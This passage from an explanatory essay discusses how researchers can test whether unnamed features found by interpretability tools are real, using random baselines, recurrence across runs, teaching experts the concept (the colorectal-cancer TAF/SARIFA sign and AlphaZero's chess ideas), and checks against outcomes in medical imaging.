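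A tool that passes a planted test may still fail on a concept with a different form. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each SAE design suits concepts of a particular shape. A standard ReLU feature responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it is poor at isolating a concept that no flat boundary can separate from the rest. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, may be an example. SynthSAEBench plants only straight directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to model.

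### Random features and untrained networks

If random features score as well as real ones, a good score is not evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B by fixing parts of an SAE at random values. In the notation used earlier, E determines when each feature fires and D determines the direction it adds when the SAE rebuilds the activity. They froze E in one version and D in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction in D could turn only slightly from its random starting point. These are the results for one SAE design:

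| Version | Variation reproduced | Accuracy of a probe using one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen D | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen D | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen E | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last column reports an intervention test. A good edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in from France to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. In a further test, a language model described features and predicted their firing. Soft-frozen features scored 0.88 and trained ones 0.90.

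No single random version in the table matches the trained SAE on everything, so Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs. Across their experiments, the trained SAE did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. They had only three training runs per version, so they may have missed real differences in some of the other 19.

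The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but within this limit training could raise a direction's similarity to almost any meaningful target to about 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31, but the editing score was still 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues' more modest claim, that these scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features, seems right.

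Frozen E is the most useful comparison for an unnamed feature, because it makes the firing patterns themselves random. About 30% of its features still got a description that predicted their firing with more than 70% accuracy. Beating Frozen E shows that the SAE has added something. But a random combination of a trained network's activity still contains some of what the network has learned, so a feature that fails to beat this baseline could still be meaningful.

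Researchers can run the same tool on an untrained copy of the network to find out what the network has learned. Korznikov and colleagues cite a study that found features even in randomly initialised language models. Simon and Zou's protein study suggests a reason, since the network with shuffled weights still had features for single types of amino acid. An untrained network passes along information about its input, so a feature that also appears there may track a real pattern that the network did not have to learn.

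### Finding the same feature again

A feature that appears in only one training run may be an accident of that run. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The other 70% could still be real. Suppose a network has 16,384 real features and each SAE has room for 4,096. If two SAEs each learned a random quarter of the real features, they would share only about 25% of what they learned.

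Finding the same feature in different networks is stronger evidence. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes features, common to four language models, that fired on only 20 to 99 of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the examples, each feature was most active at the same 15 places in all four models, which is very unlikely to be chance. But these examples were selected for perfect agreement, and they track familiar things, such as the word "free". The method also uses one set of features for all four models, which may make agreement more likely. In a test with 512 planted concepts, sharing the features did not reduce the number recovered.

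Some errors also recur. A watermark will produce a similar feature in every network trained on the same photographs, and two SAEs with the same design will tend to miss or distort the same concepts. Researchers learn more from a feature that reappears when they change the data source and the type of tool as well as the random starting point. However, a real concept would fail this test if only one network had learned it.

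### Where human concepts still get in

These tests do not need an expert to name the feature, but people still design them around cues they can think of, such as planted watermarks and swapped articles. A tool that finds a watermark may not find a subtle change in texture spread across the whole image.

People also choose which behaviour to measure. The damage from removing the bed unit was visible because "bedroom" and "youth hostel" were among the 365 classes. If another unit mattered only for photographs taken at dusk, the damage might be spread so thinly over hundreds of classes that no class average would show it. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the change in output for every photograph and comparing it with the unit's activity, without sorting the photographs into classes first.

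A test designed to avoid descriptions can still depend on human ideas of similarity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with good descriptions, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts. Human raters judged that most of the texts that failed to activate a feature looked just like the originals.

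For familiar concepts, this is a good way to find features that miss cases. But if neither the language model nor the raters can identify the rule a feature follows, the new texts may look right and still break it. The feature would then get a low score because the language model wrote texts for the wrong rule. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude nearly 80% of the 10,000 features they sampled, because these fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. Some of the excluded features could easily represent unfamiliar concepts.

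### What would support or refute a claim

These tests check whether a network has learned a particular unnamed pattern and uses it. No single test is enough, but several together could be. Suppose one in ten unnamed features is real, and 80% of the real ones and 20% of the others pass each test. A feature that passes one test has a 31% chance of being real, which rises to 64% after two passes and 88% after three.

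This calculation assumes that the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. A blend of two real signals can pass an intervention test and also turn up in a second SAE of the same design, so the second pass adds little. The tests should therefore be chosen to cover each other's weaknesses. The most convincing combination would be something like this:

1. The tool has already found planted cues that are about as rare as the feature and, as far as anyone can tell, similar in form.
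2. Researchers write down how removing and amplifying the feature will change the output, and the prediction holds on new inputs.
3. The effect is clearly larger than that of random features with the same strength and firing rate.
4. A different type of tool finds the feature again in a network trained separately, preferably on data from another source.
5. The feature does not appear in an untrained copy of the network.

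Researchers who test thousands of features should also retest the survivors on fresh data, because some will have passed by luck.

Failures differ in how much they prove, so researchers should decide in advance which results would make them give up the claim:

| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted effect does not appear on new inputs | The original effect was luck, or the rule was wrong | The new inputs are too different |
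| Random features have equally large effects | There is no evidence that the network uses this feature in particular | Other features hold the same information |
| The feature also appears in an untrained network | The network did not have to learn it | Training gave an existing pattern a new use |
| The feature never recurs in other runs | It is an accident of one SAE | The SAEs are too small, or the concept is rare |
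| The tool misses similar planted cues | Its unnamed features deserve little trust | The planted cues were unrealistic |

The first two results together would be a good reason to drop the claim if they hold after researchers have also removed the feature's neighbours. A failure to recur is weaker evidence, unless the same tool reliably recovers planted features that are just as rare. Researchers should record a feature that has neither passed nor clearly failed as unexplained, and should not count it as a discovery or an error for the tool.

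A feature that passes all of these tests may still track which scanner a hospital used, since a network can learn and use the traces a scanner leaves in an image as readily as a sign of disease. The tests can show that the network has learned and uses a pattern, but not whether people can learn it or whether it predicts anything that matters to them.

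## Teaching people a model's concept and checking it against outcomes

Researchers can't use expert labels to identify what a feature tracks if nobody has labelled that pattern. They can instead show experts examples of the feature, test whether the experts learn to recognise it in new examples, and check whether it predicts something people care about, such as survival.

If people learn to sort new examples as the feature does, there is a regularity that both they and the tool can detect. If the feature were pure noise, people could only guess, and on 200 examples, half of them with the feature, someone who guesses gets more than 58% right only about 1% of the time. But the model may not use the pattern people learned. A language model was able to describe some of Korznikov and colleagues' random features, so people could presumably learn some of those too.

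A feature that predicts an outcome is relevant to that outcome, even if no one can tell what the feature tracks. But the model may not rely on it. Only an intervention, such as removing the feature and observing the output, can show whether it does.

### Tumour cells next to fat

The best-documented example is *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021), which used microscope slides from 3,652 patients to develop a network that predicts which people with bowel cancer will die of it. The researchers did not specify which signs the network should use. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 in one group of new patients and 0.69 in another.

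Standard facts about each cancer, such as how deeply it had grown and whether it had reached the lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores. To explain more of it, Wulczyn and colleagues cut the tumour regions into small patches and used a separate network to sort them into 200 groups by appearance. This second network had learned visual similarity from ordinary pictures and had no information about survival. The share of a patient's patches in each group explained 73% of the variation in risk scores in the first set of patients and 80% in the second.

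The survival network gave patches in one group an average risk score of 2.76. The next highest group averaged 0.97, and patches where pathologists had marked cancer cells inside vessels, a known bad sign, averaged 1.03. Pathologists described the high-scoring patches as small clusters of fairly abnormal tumour cells among fat, and the researchers named the pattern the tumour–adipose feature (TAF). The network averages across all of a patient's patches, so patches like these raise the patient's score. The network clearly responds to something in them, but the scores alone can't show that it is the closeness of tumour and fat.

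Two pathologists and three non-pathologists then learned to recognise TAF by studying 50 examples, 25 typical and 25 drawn at random from the group. They also sorted 50 practice patches and saw the correct answers. In the final test of 200 new patches, half of them TAF, the pathologists got 87% and 90.5% right, and the other three got between 90% and 95.5%. All five were authors of the paper, and nobody took the test without training, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from the teaching.

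The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the computer's grouping. Their scores correspond to 26 and 19 errors, and they disagreed on 13 patches, so they must have shared 16 errors. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. They had probably learned much the same concept, one slightly different from the computer's. It isn't clear whether the pathologists or the computer were wrong about those 16 patches.

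The share of TAF patches also predicted five-year survival, with an AUC of 0.66 in the first group of patients and 0.68 in the second, not far below the full network's. TAF still predicted survival when the researchers compared only patients whose tumours were in the same depth category. Depth could otherwise have explained the result, because a tumour touches more fat when it has grown deeper into the bowel wall, and doctors already know that depth matters for survival.

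A computer had measured TAF in this analysis, so the result did not show that TAF as people had learned to recognize it would also predict survival. The same group later had pathologists score TAF. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pathologists could learn and score the feature. Survival differed mainly between patients with no TAF and patients with some, and widespread TAF made only a little further difference.

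### The same sign under a microscope

In the year that Wulczyn and colleagues published TAF, pathologists in Augsburg described a very similar feature that they had noticed under an ordinary microscope. They called it SARIFA, short for "stroma areactive invasion front areas". A bowel cancer is SARIFA-positive if a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. In one study, checking a slide took 22 seconds on average.

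*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two signs, TAF and SARIFA, and confirms that they arose independently. Märkl and colleagues report that 117 of 175 TAF patches also counted as SARIFA. If SARIFA had been the expert label, TAF would have had a precision of 0.67 on these patches, with 58 apparent errors.

Some of those errors may have been real. Among patients without SARIFA, TAF made no difference to survival, which suggests that direct contact matters more than closeness alone and that the human definition is better. The researchers who proposed SARIFA took part in this comparison, so it would be good for others to repeat it.

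TAF was an unlabelled feature, but it was close to what pathologists could already see. They recognised tumour and fat, and one group noticed the contact between them without using a network. Some of the unmatched features in other studies may be just as close to ordinary expertise. Before claiming that a model has thousands of concepts people lack, a developer should check how many of them an expert could learn in an afternoon.

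There is now much more evidence on outcomes for SARIFA than for TAF. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined studies that had adjusted for other risk factors, such as the stage of the cancer. Across seven groups totalling 5,932 patients, those with SARIFA died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). For death from any cause, the ratio was 1.53. Pathologists also agreed well about which tumours had the sign, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.92.

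All of these studies used old cases, and there were too few studies to check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished. Several of the researchers had also helped develop SARIFA. Still, the results were consistent across groups of patients from several countries and are very unlikely to be due to chance.

A sign that predicts survival in one disease may not predict it in another. Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026), in *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, found only one study of SARIFA and survival in prostate cancer, with 301 patients. The death rate was 1.29 times as high in patients with SARIFA as in those without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 2.20, so SARIFA could be linked to a higher death rate, a lower one or no difference.

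### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Wulczyn and colleagues found TAF and then taught it. Schut and colleagues instead made teaching part of the search for new concepts in their study of the chess program AlphaZero (2023; journal version 2025).

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and comparing them. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and a line it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activity that distinguished them:

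minimise the sum of the absolute values of v's entries

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. The constraint means that the concept is at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the entries small leaves most of them at zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, in order to find difficult ideas.

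This produced many candidate concepts, including some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn them. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the expert version's move in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest, and they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

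They then estimated how new each remaining concept was. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild v from the main patterns in each set:

novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

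The novelty score is a rough guide to what people know. It compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea could therefore look new even if a grandmaster understands it, because the grandmaster seldom gets the chance to use it or avoids it as too risky against a human opponent.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in the human test. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried four new ones for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

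| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent of each other, a change this large would happen by luck only a few per cent of the time. But the puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. The grandmasters may also have got used to the task. Unlike the student network, they were not compared with a control that learned from random positions. If another group had studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and improved just as much, the gain would have come from learning AlphaZero's general style rather than any particular concept.

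The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. After the lesson, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

As with TAF, the ideas seem to be new combinations of familiar parts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the protection around Black's king, then retreats the bishop to its best square. The grandmaster moved it to that square directly, and called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing it. Players have long used bishops to provoke pawn moves. Schut and colleagues think the new element may be giving up the queen for a lasting advantage, which the weakness makes possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

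Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster had probably not learned the concept and suggested that teaching it might require more examples.

In chess, the natural outcome test is whether players win more games after learning the concept. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its preferred moves are probably good, but a plan that works for AlphaZero may be too hard for a person to carry out. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the grandmasters' results improved.

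The researchers tested whether AlphaZero relies on the directions their method finds. When they strengthened the direction for a known strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The puzzles came from a human-made collection, so the result is stronger evidence for the method in general than for any of the new concepts.

### Training on pain instead of radiologists' grades

A model can also be trained on outcomes instead of expert labels. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 by looking for signs such as a narrowed joint. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays.

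Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients. Radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the difference, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If the average difference were 10 points, it would fall to 9.1 among patients with the same grade and to 5.7 among patients with the same network prediction. Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the standard grades leave out. A network feature that tracked it would have looked like a source of errors in any comparison with those grades.

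Their network provides a score, but not a sign that a radiologist could learn to see. Part of this result could also come from the network detecting patients' race, which Gichoya and colleagues showed networks can often do from medical images. Such a network could predict more pain for Black patients without measuring anything about arthritis. This explanation is much less plausible if the score also predicts pain among patients of the same race.

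### An unexplained feature in abdominal scans

Radiologists recognised some of Holland and colleagues' features, such as I76, which they identified as distended bowel. The researchers also tested all their features, including those from reports and laboratory results, against outcomes, using 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after a scan. This gave 604,185 pairs of a feature and a diagnosis. To limit chance matches, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by this number, and 4,463 pairs still passed.

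Feature I87 is a better candidate for an unfamiliar concept than I76. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature. Of these 96 associations, 91 appeared again in new patients from the same hospital, 93 at a second hospital and 73 at a third group of hospitals in another state.

Nobody yet knows what I87 tracks. It tends to be active in patients who have had their gallbladder removed and, less strongly, in those with signs of liver disease, but neither fully explains its predictions. When Holland and colleagues covered small parts of 15 scans, I87's activity depended mostly on the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. They suggest it may be an imaging sign that medicine has not recognised, though it could also be a mixture of known signs.

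A sensible next step would be to test whether radiologists can learn to recognise the I87 pattern. They could study 50 scans with high I87 activity, practise on 50 more with feedback, and then sort new ones, as the readers did for TAF. If they learned the pattern, they could probably say which part of it they were using, and doctors could look for a cause.

Even this would not show that the CT network uses I87 for anything, which would still take an intervention on the feature itself.

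### Outcomes that a feature predicts for the wrong reason

A feature can predict an outcome because both have the same cause. Fluid in the abdomen, for example, may predict liver cancer because scarring of the liver can lead to both. Holland and colleagues therefore adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking and alcohol use, and for up to ten other features that predicted the same diagnosis. After this adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained. The feature for abdominal fluid went from 68 associations to 14, and I87 went from 96 to 52.

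Adjustment works only for causes that somebody has measured. Suppose a hospital scans 200 very ill patients with a portable machine and 800 other patients with an ordinary one, and 80 in each group die. A feature that detects the portable machine would pick out patients with four times the death rate of the others, though it tracks nothing in their bodies. Comparing patients scanned on the same machine would expose the problem, but testing the feature at another hospital might not, because that hospital may also keep its portable machine for the sickest patients.

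Treatment can cause a similar problem. Wulczyn and colleagues note that their patients may have received different treatments, which could affect both survival and how the tissue looked. All of the patients came from one institution in Austria. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* applied a similar approach to the spread of bowel cancer. Its machine-learned tissue features were still associated with spread in an external group of patients after the researchers controlled for known risk factors.

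Adjustment can also remove too much. If one feature detects an early stage of a disease and another detects a later stage, adjusting for the later one could make the early one look useless. Holland and colleagues tried to avoid this by not adjusting for features strongly correlated with the one they were testing, but they say correlation alone can't distinguish a shared cause from a consequence.

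Many outcomes are also human labels of a kind. A diagnosis enters a patient's record only if a doctor recognises the disease and somebody codes it. If a feature tracks an illness that doctors don't yet recognise, there may be no code for it to predict. Death is less open to this problem, although the bowel cancer studies also relied on somebody's judgement of what the patient had died from.

### Learning the wrong cue

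People may pass a teaching test by learning to spot something that accompanies the feature. The test patches for TAF came from tumour regions, and consisted of 100 TAF patches and 100 random patches from outside the TAF group. Suppose every TAF patch contained obvious fat and only 15 of the others did. Someone who ignored the tumour cells and answered "yes" whenever they saw fat would get 185 of the 200 right, or 92.5%. That is within the range of the five readers' scores, so we can't tell from their scores whether they learned to look for tumour cells next to fat or just for fat.

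Harder examples would test whether the readers had learned the same concept as the model's feature. Researchers could add patches in which a band of connective tissue separates the tumour from plenty of fat, and patches in which a single group of tumour cells touches a small amount of fat. If the readers and the feature gave different answers on these patches, the readers would have learned a different concept, which might be more useful than the original, as SARIFA seems to be.

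The same applies to the survival result. The most direct check is whether newly trained readers' labels predict outcomes, because a reader who has learned the wrong cue may agree with the feature on most patches and still fail to identify the patients at risk. A control group would also help. If half the readers studied TAF patches and half studied random patches from the same slides, any difference between the groups in the final test would come from the lesson.

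Teaching is harder to test fairly when it adapts to the student. Kim and colleagues propose conversations between a language model and a student in which the student's answers shape the rest of the lesson, so every lesson is different. They recommend checking whether the student does better at some real task afterwards. Researchers could still randomly assign students to a lesson on the concept or on something else, and give everyone the same final test.

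### Concepts that nobody learns

A real concept may fail the teaching test just because the lesson was too short. The grandmasters saw only four puzzles per concept before the final test, and four examples would not be enough to teach a radiologist to recognize most diseases. Before giving up on a feature, researchers should try more examples, feedback after every answer, and pictures that exaggerate the pattern.

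Choosing concepts by whether someone can learn them favours concepts close to what the learner already knows, a problem that expert labels share. Schut and colleagues' first filter may have removed some real concepts because the student network was too weak to learn them. Success in a teaching test is therefore much more informative than failure.

If a feature that nobody can learn keeps predicting an outcome in new hospitals and after careful adjustment, doctors could still use it as a measurement. They already rely on blood tests for substances they can't see. But chemists know what a cholesterol test measures and can check it against samples of known concentration. Nobody can check an unnamed feature this way, so doctors might not notice if a new scanner changed the feature's readings.
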